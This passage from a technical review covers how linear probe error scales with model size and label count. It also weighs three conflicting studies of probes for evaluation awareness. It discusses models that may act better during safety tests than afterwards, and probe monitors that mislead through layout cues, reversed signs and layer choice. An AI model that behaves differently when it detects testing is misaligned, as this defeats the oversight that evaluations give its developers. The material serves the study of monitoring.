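The fitted equation is error = A·N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α is the steepness of the line on log-log axes. The fit gave A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. Each doubling of model size therefore cuts the predicted error by about 14%, since 2^(−0.216) is about 0.86. Every model's error was within 0.012 of the fitted value.

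This concept clearly sharpens with model size. It is already present in the smallest model in the family, at 0.5B parameters, which has an AUROC of 0.82. The formula can't be used to find the size at which models begin to tell true from false. Extended to smaller models, it reaches the chance error of 0.5 at about 3.5 million parameters. Error can't keep rising below that size, so the line must bend somewhere outside the measured range.

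### The label law

With few labels, every model's probe starts near an error of 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards a floor, the E(N) of the size law. Wu and Wei needed a function for the fraction of that distance still left after D labels. They tried six standard ones, and the best with a single constant was

fraction left = D₀ / (D + D₀).

With no labels, the fraction is 1. At D = D₀ it is one half, so D₀ is the number of labels at which a probe's error has fallen halfway to its floor.

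They then fitted D₀ separately for each Qwen2.5 model. In order of size, the values were about 8,200, 2,000, 980, 2,100, 850, 1,400 and 240. They fall overall, but not at every step: the 7B and 32B models need more labels than the next smaller model. Against size on logarithmic axes, the slope was −0.51 with a standard error of 0.15. Wu and Wei rounded it to −1/2 and wrote D₀ = B/√N, which gives the full law:

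E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,427.

A probe on a model four times larger thus needs half as many labels to reach its halfway point, even though it has more weights to fit. The all-layer probe grows from 21,504 weights on the 0.5B model to 655,360 on the 72B, while its halfway point falls by a factor of more than 30.

The direction of the effect is better established than its rate. When Wu and Wei let the exponent on N vary instead of fixing it at 1/2, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the five families on the truth task. Replacing the seven halfway points with the single constant B raises the typical miss across the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements from 0.017 to 0.030, and the worst miss is 0.115.

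Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a similar effect on another task. They trained probes on Qwen3 models to detect spam, using very few spam emails and many ordinary ones. With the same number of spam examples, probes on larger models generally did better, most clearly when there were ten or fewer, though not every increase in size helped. They used only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. This makes it less likely that small models did worse simply because they couldn't recognise spam, but the test emails could differ between models.

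### One threshold, three conclusions

Together, the two laws show that the model size at which a concept seems to appear can depend on the number of labels. The table gives the AUROC the laws predict for the all-layer probe on true and false statements in Qwen2.5.

| Model | 200 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
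| 3B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 7B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 32B | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 72B | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

If a study required an AUROC of at least 0.70, as Aamir and Bin Adil did for their capitulation direction, its conclusion about the same Qwen2.5 models would depend on the number of labels. With 200 labels, it would conclude that none of the models distinguishes true statements from false ones. With 1,000, it would conclude that the concept appears at 14B, and with 10,000, that even the smallest model has it.

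This example covers one probe and one task, and its predictions are approximate. The 72B model learns faster than the shared constant implies. Its own halfway point of 240 labels gives a predicted AUROC of about 0.70 with 200 labels, instead of 0.65.

The measured curves are also less regular than the table. Wu and Wei report how many labels each model needed to reach an AUROC of 0.80: 310,000 at 0.5B, 11,000 at the next size up, 3,100 at 3B, 6,200 at 7B, 2,100 at 14B, 4,700 at 32B and 480 at 72B. A study with 3,500 labels and a threshold of 0.80 would therefore detect the concept at 3B, 14B and 72B but not at 7B or 32B.

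Using a simpler probe doesn't close the gap between model sizes. The last-token probe learns faster than the all-layer probe at every size and beats it when labels are few, by as much as 0.28 in AUROC on the 72B model. But according to the fitted curves, 200 labels bring the last-token probe's error about 21% of the way to its floor at 0.5B and about 83% at 72B. Researchers can check whether they have enough labels by training each probe on several label counts. If the small model's error is still falling at the largest count, its score doesn't yet measure what a probe could read from that model.

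### Other families, tasks and probes

Both laws hold in the other families, but with different constants. The last column gives the number of labels an all-layer probe would need to get halfway to its error floor on an 8B-parameter model.

| Family | Sizes probed | Error multiplier per doubling | Labels to halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Four, 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | Four, E2B to 31B | 0.79 | 440 |
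| Qwen2.5 | Seven, 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | Two, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | Three, 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 510 |

The OLMo-3 result does little to test the form of the law, since a line fits any two points. Slopes fitted to only a few model sizes are unreliable. Wu and Wei refitted the size law to every set of Qwen2.5 models adjacent in size. With two models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so one pair showed error rising slightly with size. With three, α was always positive but still ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. α settled only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Many interpretability studies compare two or three models over a narrower range, so their estimates of a trend's strength can easily be wrong.

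The task affects how quickly error falls with model size about as much as the model family does. On Qwen2.5, each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.75 for general harm and sycophancy, 0.86 for truth, 0.87 for jailbreaks, 0.88 for prompt injection and 0.89 for policy violations. The size law fits policy violations worst: it is off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for the other tasks. Wu and Wei suspect that the policy-violation labels are noisy, because they come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models. The label law is typically off by 0.040 to 0.045 on general harm, policy violations and prompt injection. For general harm and prompt injection, the error falls more gradually than the law's formula can fit, and adding a constant for the steepness of the curve reduces the typical miss to about 0.015 or less.

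The choice of probe also changes the apparent effect of model size. On truth, α is 0.28 for the last-token probe and 0.22 for the all-layer probe. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC is 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. The small model evidently has usable information at other layers or tokens that the last-token probe misses. Part of the last-token probe's steeper trend therefore reflects where the information is rather than how much of it the model has.

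The small models' higher probe error does not seem to come from concepts being encoded nonlinearly. When Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe's linear classifier with a small neural network on the same activations, average AUROC over 13 models changed by less than 0.005.

Layer choice has a similar effect. At every size of Qwen2.5, the last-token probe did best between 64% and 80% of the way through the layers. With 100,000 labels, probing the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 on the 72B. A study that probed the last layer of every model would therefore overstate the difference in error between the smallest and largest by 0.066, even though it treated all the models alike.

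### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei tested whether the size law could predict the error of models it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the error of the next larger one. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest models already probed, with error plotted against the logarithm of size, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

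A prediction that misses by 0.02 is close when the measured error is 0.20 but not when it is 0.06, so Wu and Wei also counted how often predictions came within 25% of the measured value. The size law's predictions did so in 72% of cases, compared with 49% when they assumed that the next model would have the same error as the last one. That simpler assumption does fairly well because models of neighbouring sizes have similar errors.

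Predicting across the whole range of label counts was harder, and 47% of those predictions were within 0.02 of the actual value. The 72 predictions overlap heavily because they reuse the same models and tasks.

The laws can also help in choosing between adding labels and moving to the next larger model. In 45 cases, either option would reach a target error, but one needed clearly less compute, measured as parameters multiplied by labels. This measure leaves out the price of the labels themselves. Using the laws identified the option that needed less compute in 33 cases. The best alternative rule, moving to a larger model once the current learning curve flattens, identified it in 26.

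Scaling laws for task performance have often failed to hold, which is a reason to keep checking the laws for probe error. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed attempts to predict task performance at larger scales from the pretraining loss of smaller models. They found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases, and small changes in the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. The laws for probe error have held up better so far, but only one research team has tested them, on one collection of datasets.

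### How the metric shapes the trend

The Qwen2.5 results can look like a plateau when plotted as AUROC, which flattens towards 1 as models grow, but they form a straight line when plotted as error on logarithmic axes. By the size law, doubling a 0.5B model improves AUROC by about 0.024 and doubling a 36B model improves it by about 0.009, although both remove 14% of the remaining error. The AUROC plot therefore shows how many more pairs the probe ranks correctly, while the logarithmic plot shows that the proportional gains in Qwen2.5 are not slowing.

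A pass mark can turn steady progress into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, sets this out in a simple form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a score that rises smoothly with scale s,

z = a log s + b,

and a benchmark that reports 1 if z is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size, even though nothing sudden happens to z. The 1,000-label column in the table of predicted scores behaves the same way: it rises by 0.03 to 0.05 at each step, but with a pass mark of 0.70 it reads as four failures followed by three passes.

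The share of datasets that pass a probe test can rise gradually with model size, even though each dataset can only pass or fail, if different datasets reach the pass mark at different sizes. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether linear probes could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 67 datasets, using 25 models. The share of datasets with a successful probe ranged from 13.4% in Pythia-14M to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, and model size was its best predictor.

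Researchers have had the same argument about what models can do. In a 2023 passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models because of the metric. The standard example is exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how it magnifies small gains in the reliability of each step. If an answer takes ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole answer is right 3% of the time. This rises to 35% at 90% per step and 82% at 98%.

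The metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that Schaeffer and colleagues' test can miss real jumps. Under the test's cutoff, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing an emergent ability.

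Probe studies also report abrupt changes with model size that don't come from applying an accuracy threshold. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to test whether Pythia models retained information about which items in a prompt belonged together. Accuracy stayed near chance at 160M and 410M, while models of 1B and above all finished between 0.65 and 0.71. This looks more like an onset than a power law. But the probe read a fixed middle layer, which may suit the larger models better. Ruling out a shortage of labels for the small models' probes would also require a learning curve at each size.

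### What the falling error measures

A probe for truth can only succeed on facts the model has learned, and larger models learn more facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) prompted models to list academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. Across 16 models from 1B to 405B parameters, reference quality rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Larger models also correctly cited more obscure papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern for rare facts in the BLOOM family.

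The truth dataset deliberately includes obscure subjects, so knowledge could account for much of its trend. Suppose a probe ranks every statement perfectly if the model knows the fact, and places all other statements in the middle in random order. It then goes wrong only when both statements in a comparison are unknown, and only half the time. If the model knows a share k of the facts, the error is

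E = (1 − k)² / 2.

An error of 0.18 corresponds to k = 40%, and an error of 0.056 to k = 67%. A rise in knowledge from 40% to 67% would therefore produce the whole measured improvement, even if the models represented truth no better. These percentages are not measurements, but they show that the size law for truth does not distinguish greater knowledge from better representation of truth.

Knowledge of obscure facts is less likely to explain the results for general harm, where the error falls faster. Both "twenty pound notes" and "stage money" appear in most models' training data, but distinguishing a question about printing the first from one about printing the second requires understanding what the request is for.

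Wu and Wei tried to remove the influence of knowledge from the sycophancy dataset by keeping a fact only if Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct judged its true version true and its false version false. They reasoned that larger models would know these facts too. The filter is weak because a model guessing at random would pass 25% of pairs. About 72,000 of the roughly 576,000 pairs in the truth dataset passed, or 12%, so many of those kept may be lucky guesses.

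The name of this dataset can also mislead. In every example the assistant agrees with the user, in words that Wu and Wei fixed in advance, and the label records whether the claim it agrees with is false. A probe can therefore score well by detecting false claims, and its score does not measure whether the model tends to flatter users. Similarly, the jailbreak and prompt injection labels record whether the enclosed request is harmful, so those probes do not detect the attack itself. The six size laws describe how well probes can detect properties of a given text, and a model's own tendencies might change with size in a different way.

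The results above are for base models, but safety teams monitor models that have had further training. Wu and Wei also ran the last-token probe on the truth task for all seven Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with up to 100,000 labels. Error again fell with size, with α = 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the base models. At every size, the Instruct model's error was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base model's. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the Instruct models' error in all 56 combinations of size and label count, by 0.084 on average. In a comparison between a small base model and a large Instruct model, this difference would look like an effect of size.

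Probe error also falls with more pretraining when model size is fixed. On OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error on truth was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second. Under the OLMo-3 family's size law, the drop during the second stage alone is equivalent to increasing the parameter count about 3.5-fold.

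## Evaluation awareness: three studies that disagree

Safety researchers would also like a law relating model size to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than afterwards. Three studies have fitted the same kind of probe for evaluation awareness to models of many sizes. One found a power law, another found that trends differ between model families, and the third found that probe readings have little relation to how well models recognise a test when asked.

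Evaluation awareness is a narrow part of situational awareness, which covers what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels:

1. The system can identify itself as an AI.
2. It can distinguish operating contexts, such as evaluation and deployment.
3. It understands how its developers trained it.
4. It reasons about what its outputs mean for its own future.
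5. It predicts its own behaviour and limitations.

Nearly all the probe comparisons across sizes concern the second level.

### The shared recipe

The three studies follow a method that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, developed on a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the version used for size comparisons, it works as follows:

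1. Take 203 short multiple-choice questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B.
2. Make two copies of each question. End one with the letter of the answer that means "this is a test" and the other with the letter of the opposite answer.
3. At every layer, record the residual stream at the answer letter and average the difference between the two copies. This gives one mean-difference direction per layer.
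4. Run 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) through the model. Half are labelled as evaluation and half as deployment. A request to write a lecture is a typical deployment prompt.
5. Score each prompt by its average projection on the direction, s = (1/T) Σ v·h(ℓ, t), where T is the number of tokens, and compute the AUROC at each layer.
6. Report the best layer.

On the 70B model, Nguyen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517. Classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598.

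The two copies of each question differ only in their last letter, so the direction separates two answers about being tested. It may also separate real tests from real conversations, depending on how well it transfers. The same 400 prompts were used to choose the layer and to compute the final score. This gave the direction an advantage over the random direction, which was tried at only one layer.

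### A power law and the family left out

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the recipe to models from 0.27B to 70B parameters. They plotted the distance of the best AUROC from 0.5 against model size and reported a power law of the form

|AUROC − 0.5| = c N^β,

where N is the number of parameters. They proposed using it to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. The paper gives no values for c and β, and its plot shows a smoothed trend line through the points.

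In their abstract, Chaudhary and colleagues report 15 models from four families, but they list only ten sizes for those families: five of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one of GPT-OSS. The other five models may be the Qwen2.5 models they ran and then left out of the main analysis. Gemma 3 is the only one of the four families with more than two sizes, and the layer-by-layer readings of its 27B model did not follow the family's pattern. A trend across families also mixes size with other differences, such as chat templates. On GPT-OSS-20B, the default template gave a much higher best score than two alternatives.

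Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its readings looked anomalous, and they cited reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. According to their appendix, the Qwen2.5 readings do not rise with size. Leaving out a family that breaks the trend makes the evidence for the trend look stronger than it is.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) adds Qwen2.5 back, with six sizes of it among the 11 models studied. Manek also asked each model to label the 400 SAD prompts as evaluation or deployment.

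| Model | Best probe AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
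| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, probe scores in Qwen2.5 rise, fall and partly recover, while those in Gemma 2 fall throughout. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest probe score, but its own answers are no more accurate than chance. It gave usable answers to only 60% of the prompts, so its accuracy was measured on about 240 of them.

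Manek also checked whether Qwen2.5 had memorised the SAD prompts. One test gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its completion with the real ending. The overlap, measured by ROUGE-L (where 1 is a perfect match), was between 0.114 and 0.158 for all 11 models, with no sign that Qwen stood out. The other test compared perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on these prompts and on similar questions from elsewhere in SAD. Memorised prompts should have lower perplexity, but all 11 models had higher perplexity on the test prompts, by factors of 1.18 to 6.31.

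These checks make word-for-word memorisation unlikely. They are weaker evidence against looser familiarity, because the test prompts may be harder to predict than the comparison questions, and the two sets overlap. But they remove the stated reason for excluding Qwen from this benchmark.

### Probes that point the wrong way

The direction in the recipe runs from the "not a test" answer to the "test" answer. If it keeps that meaning on new prompts, evaluation prompts should score higher than deployment prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues measure only how far the AUROC is from 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.25, which usually ranks deployment prompts above evaluation prompts, counts as much as one with an AUROC of 0.75. Such a backwards probe shows that the activations differ between the two groups, but it is poor evidence that the difference concerns being tested, because it scores deployment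 prompts as more like the "test" answer.

Manek's measure can select only layers where the probe ranks evaluation and deployment prompts in one order, and that order appears to be backwards. Manek defines the direction as evaluation minus deployment but treats deployment as the positive class in the AUROC, so a score above 0.5 means that deployment prompts lie further along the evaluation direction. All 11 best scores in the table are above 0.5. A layer where the probe worked as intended would score below 0.5 and could never be chosen. Manek warns against reading meaning into the sign, because the direction comes from one answer token while the score averages over every token of the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues had the same reversal, with test-like prompts receiving the lower scores.

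The two measures can therefore rank the same models differently. Suppose a small model's layers score from 0.45 to 0.70 and a large model's from 0.20 to 0.60. Manek's measure falls from 0.70 to 0.60 as size increases, while Chaudhary and colleagues' measure, the distance from chance, rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

Low-scoring layers are common enough for this to matter. The third study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), applies the recipe to 36 model versions from seven families and reports both the average AUROC across layers and the best layer's AUROC. In 12 of the 36 versions, the average is below 0.5, even though the best layer scores between 0.60 and 0.79.

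Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the token mismatch by taking both the direction and the score from the last token. Their 16 pairs of prompts tell the model that it is talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested the direction on ordinary chats and on questions from an honesty benchmark. The six models ranged from 7B to 49B and included two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo 3. The best layer in each model scored above 0.7. Some layers still fell below chance, especially in the Olmo models, so the token mismatch cannot be the only cause of reversed readings.

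### How much chance and layer choice add

Even a useless probe rarely scores exactly 0.5. With m evaluation prompts and n deployment prompts, its AUROC has a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

which is 0.029 for 200 of each. Picking the best of many layers adds to this. If the layers were independent, the best of 24 useless ones, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, would score about 0.556 on average, and the best of 64, as in Qwen2.5-32B, about 0.568. Counting backwards probes as successes raises these to about 0.565 and 0.575. Deeper models thus get an advantage of roughly 0.01, and probably less in practice, because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

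That is too little to explain the trends. The drop of 0.102 between Qwen2.5-3B and 7B is about three times the standard error of the difference, if the two models' errors are independent. The fall in Gemma 2 from 2B to 27B is between four and five times its standard error. But the gap of 0.024 between Qwen2.5-14B and 32B could easily be due to chance.

The prompts are a bigger worry. The formula assumes that the two groups of prompts are alike except for their labels, but a prompt's length alone gives an AUROC of 0.584. Any direction that responds to length, punctuation or topic will separate the groups somewhat, and a search over layers will select the layer where it separates them best. A fair baseline would draw many random directions in each model and select the best layer for each of them too. Neither Chaudhary and colleagues nor Manek reports such a baseline.

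### Does the best layer move with size?

Manek's main finding is that the best layer comes earlier in larger models. It lies near the end of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, halfway through the 7B, and among the first two layers of the 14B and 32B. In Gemma 2, its relative depth falls from 0.89 and 0.98 in the smaller models to 0.30 in the largest. Manek cautiously suggests that small models may detect tests from local cues that need a lot of processing, whereas large models capture the overall context early.

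The earliest readings fit a less interesting explanation better. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best layer is the first of 48. By the paper's definitions, the activations there are the input to the first layer, where each token's vector comes straight from a lookup table and contains nothing about the surrounding text. The vectors at the answer tokens are then simply those of the letters A and B, and the mean difference is

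v = (p − q)(e_A − e_B),

where e_A and e_B are the vectors for the two letters, and p and q are the shares of pairs in which the "test" answer is A or B. With 203 pairs, p and q cannot be equal. After scaling to unit length, v is just the direction from one letter to the other, whatever the questions were about. A probe built on it gives every word a fixed score and averages them. If it reaches 0.754, it does so because the two groups of SAD prompts use different words.

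This depends on how the layers were numbered. Some of the reported depths don't match the stated definition (0.56, for example, is not a whole number of 28ths), so the count may be off by one. If so, the vectors would have passed through one layer and would contain some context. But when the best layer is this early, vocabulary is the first explanation to suspect. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-32B scored highest at layer 2, and they treated that result as an anomaly.

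Nayan and colleagues' results allow a direct check on four of the models. Each cell gives the best AUROC and the relative depth where it occurred. Tuned versions were trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Manek | Nayan and colleagues, tuned version | Nayan and colleagues, base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 at 0.89 | 0.687 at 0.88 | 0.675 at 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 at 0.98 | 0.707 at 0.10 | 0.755 at 0.10 |
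| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 at 0.38 | 0.860 at 0.40 | 0.770 at 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 at 0.43 | 0.696 at 0.44 | 0.757 at 0.07 |

The Llama readings agree closely with the tuned versions, which shows that different researchers can reproduce the method. The Gemma 2 readings differ, with the 9B scoring higher than the 2B in Nayan and colleagues' data and its best layer near the start instead of the end. The two smaller models are therefore not reliable evidence of a falling trend in Gemma 2.

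The best layer can also change while the weights stay the same. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns step-by-step reasoning on or off. Nayan and colleagues found that the best layer of Qwen3-14B was layer 33 of 39 with reasoning off (AUROC 0.684) and layer 6 with it on (AUROC 0.696). In the 8B model, turning reasoning on moved the best layer from 20 to 4. These shifts are as large as many of those Manek attributes to model size.

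*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) offers a reason for this instability. Henry fitted mean-difference directions for 17 other concepts, such as sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 base models, and measured how far apart each concept's two classes lay at each layer. The resulting curve usually has more than one peak, with an average of 2.2 per concept and model. When two peaks are about equally high, a small change in the prompts can move the maximum from one end of the model to the other.

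With several peaks, a researcher needs a rule for which one counts. Henry split each model's layers into regions around the peaks and took the layer just after a region's end as its depth. Different rules gave opposite trends on the Pythia models:

| Which region counts | Relative depth in Pythia-70M | Relative depth in Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The shallowest | 0.627 | 0.412 |
| All, averaged | 0.730 | 0.681 |
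| The one with the highest overall score | 0.725 | 0.874 |
| The deepest | 0.833 | 0.972 |

The first version of the paper reported that depth increased with size on Pythia. Henry withdrew that claim in the second version because the direction of the trend depends on the rule. None of these trends is steady across the eight sizes. Manek's rule, which takes the best layer overall, is closest to the third row, where depth increases with size. Depth shifts the opposite way in Qwen2.5, though the concepts and models differ.

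Directions fitted to Gemma 2 2B are also less stable. Henry split 250 pairs of examples into halves and fitted a direction to each. In seven models from other families, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical. In Gemma 2 2B the average was 0.76, and the two halves led to the same layer for only 3 of 16 concepts. Henry estimates that this model would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. The fitted formula, cos = 1/(1 + 49/n), gives a similarity of about 0.81 for two directions each based on n = 203 pairs. The evaluation questions are much shorter than Henry's passages, so the exact figure may not carry over, but a probe whose direction changes this much when refitted on one model size cannot support a fine comparison with another size.

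### What the reruns show about size

Nayan and colleagues' tuned Gemma 3 models do follow the claimed trend, with their best AUROC rising from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B. Half of the ten models that Chaudhary and colleagues list are also Gemma 3 models. But the base versions of Nayan and colleagues' three models show no such rise, scoring 0.761, 0.772 and 0.696. The tuned Qwen2 models don't either, scoring 0.707 at 0.5B, 0.659 at 1.5B and 0.675 at 7B. In Qwen3 with reasoning on, the five sizes from 0.6B to 14B score 0.734, 0.700, 0.729, 0.778 and 0.696.

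A small set of labels would, if anything, weaken the smaller models' probes, as the label law in the previous section describes, and so produce a rise with size. Most families show no such rise, so the power law looks like a pattern in one family's tuned models. Using a measure that ignores the sign and excluding Qwen both make the pattern stronger.

The recipe's scores are also a poor guide to how readable the distinction is in general. On Gemma 2 9B, Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic regression directly on labelled SAD prompts, and it scored 0.996, compared with 0.707 for the best direction from the recipe. The activations therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly. The recipe's scores vary between models because a direction learned from one kind of text fits another kind better in some models than in others.

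### Asking the models

Whether a model can recognise a test when asked is a separate question, and the answers change differently with size.

Nayan and colleagues showed 500 chat transcripts to 37 model versions and asked whether each transcript came from an evaluation. Models with 2B parameters or fewer performed close to chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. On average, AUROC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in model size.

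Training a model to follow instructions had a larger effect than increasing its size. It raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 in the families where versions with and without this training could be compared, with the largest gain in Gemma 2 9B. At 0.07 per tenfold increase in size, a model would have to grow more than 200-fold to match that largest gain. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3 made no reliable difference.

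Tuning also changes the internal direction. Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from several training stages, and Heidari and colleagues compared the directions before and after each one. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the first tuned version's was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B. Later stages hardly changed the direction, with similarities of at least 0.998.

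Across models, the probe readings do not predict the answers. Nayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.11 between the two. The correlation calculated from Manek's table, where both measures use the same prompts, is −0.26, which is compatible with no relation given only 11 models. Qwen2.5-3B has one of the highest probe scores, but its accuracy of 0.475 is no better than guessing (with 400 prompts, the standard error at chance is 0.025). Accuracy in Gemma 2 falls from 0.770 at 2B to 0.507 at 27B, yet the tuned 27B is among the best models on Nayan and colleagues' transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.693. Whether a model recognises a test appears to depend heavily on the kind of test and on how the researcher phrases the question.

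A third measure is how often models mention being evaluated without being asked. Heidari and colleagues had another model check 3,000 responses from each model for such remarks. The share with some sign of awareness was nearly the same in Qwen3-8B (5.4%) and Qwen3-32B (5.3%), but higher in Olmo 3 32B (6.1%) than in Olmo 3 7B (3.2%). Across prompts, the rank correlation between these signs and the probe's score was below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer.

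Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to test whether the direction affects behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found almost no effect from steering at a single layer in three models. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once lowered its AUROC on the transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while steering with a random direction gave 0.685. Heidari and colleagues found that steering increased remarks about evaluation by at most about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 points in the 32B. These are single comparisons at different strengths and layers, so they do not establish a trend with size, but they do not suggest that larger models depend more on the direction.

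### Format or intent

Test prompts usually have lettered options, fixed templates and a neutral tone, while real requests are informal. A probe could separate the two by layout without detecting any concept of being tested.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that separately varied whether the text came from a benchmark and whether it was laid out like a benchmark question. The dataset has four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, conversational lines from a dialogue benchmark, real user requests, and similar requests rewritten as benchmark questions. A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and real requests. A paired probe was trained on all four kinds, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

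| Prompt | Correct label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational line from a benchmark | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe relies entirely on layout, not style, since rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The paired probe does much better, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has a concept of testing, because the probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same four sources. It may have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark by its content.

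Nayan and colleagues used this dataset to see which models could recognise tests without layout cues. The best AUROC fell from 0.714 on the chat transcripts to 0.622, and it came from a different model, the tuned Gemma 3 1B, so the models no longer ranked by size. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance. Layout may not account for the whole drop, because the datasets also differ in other ways: one contains whole conversations and the other single messages. Still, much of the 0.07 gain per tenfold increase in size seems to have come from recognising what benchmarks look like.

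This table compares the probes for Gemma 3 in the same way. Each cell gives the best AUROC and the relative depth where it occurs, first on the SAD prompts and then on the dataset that separates layout from purpose.

| Model | SAD prompts | Layout separated from purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, tuned | 0.680 at 0.44 | 0.745 at 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.755 at 0.39 | 0.673 at 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 0.810 at 0.34 | 0.728 at 1.00 |
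| Gemma 3 1B, base | 0.761 at 0.64 | 0.697 at 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.772 at 0.97 | 0.752 at 0.06 |
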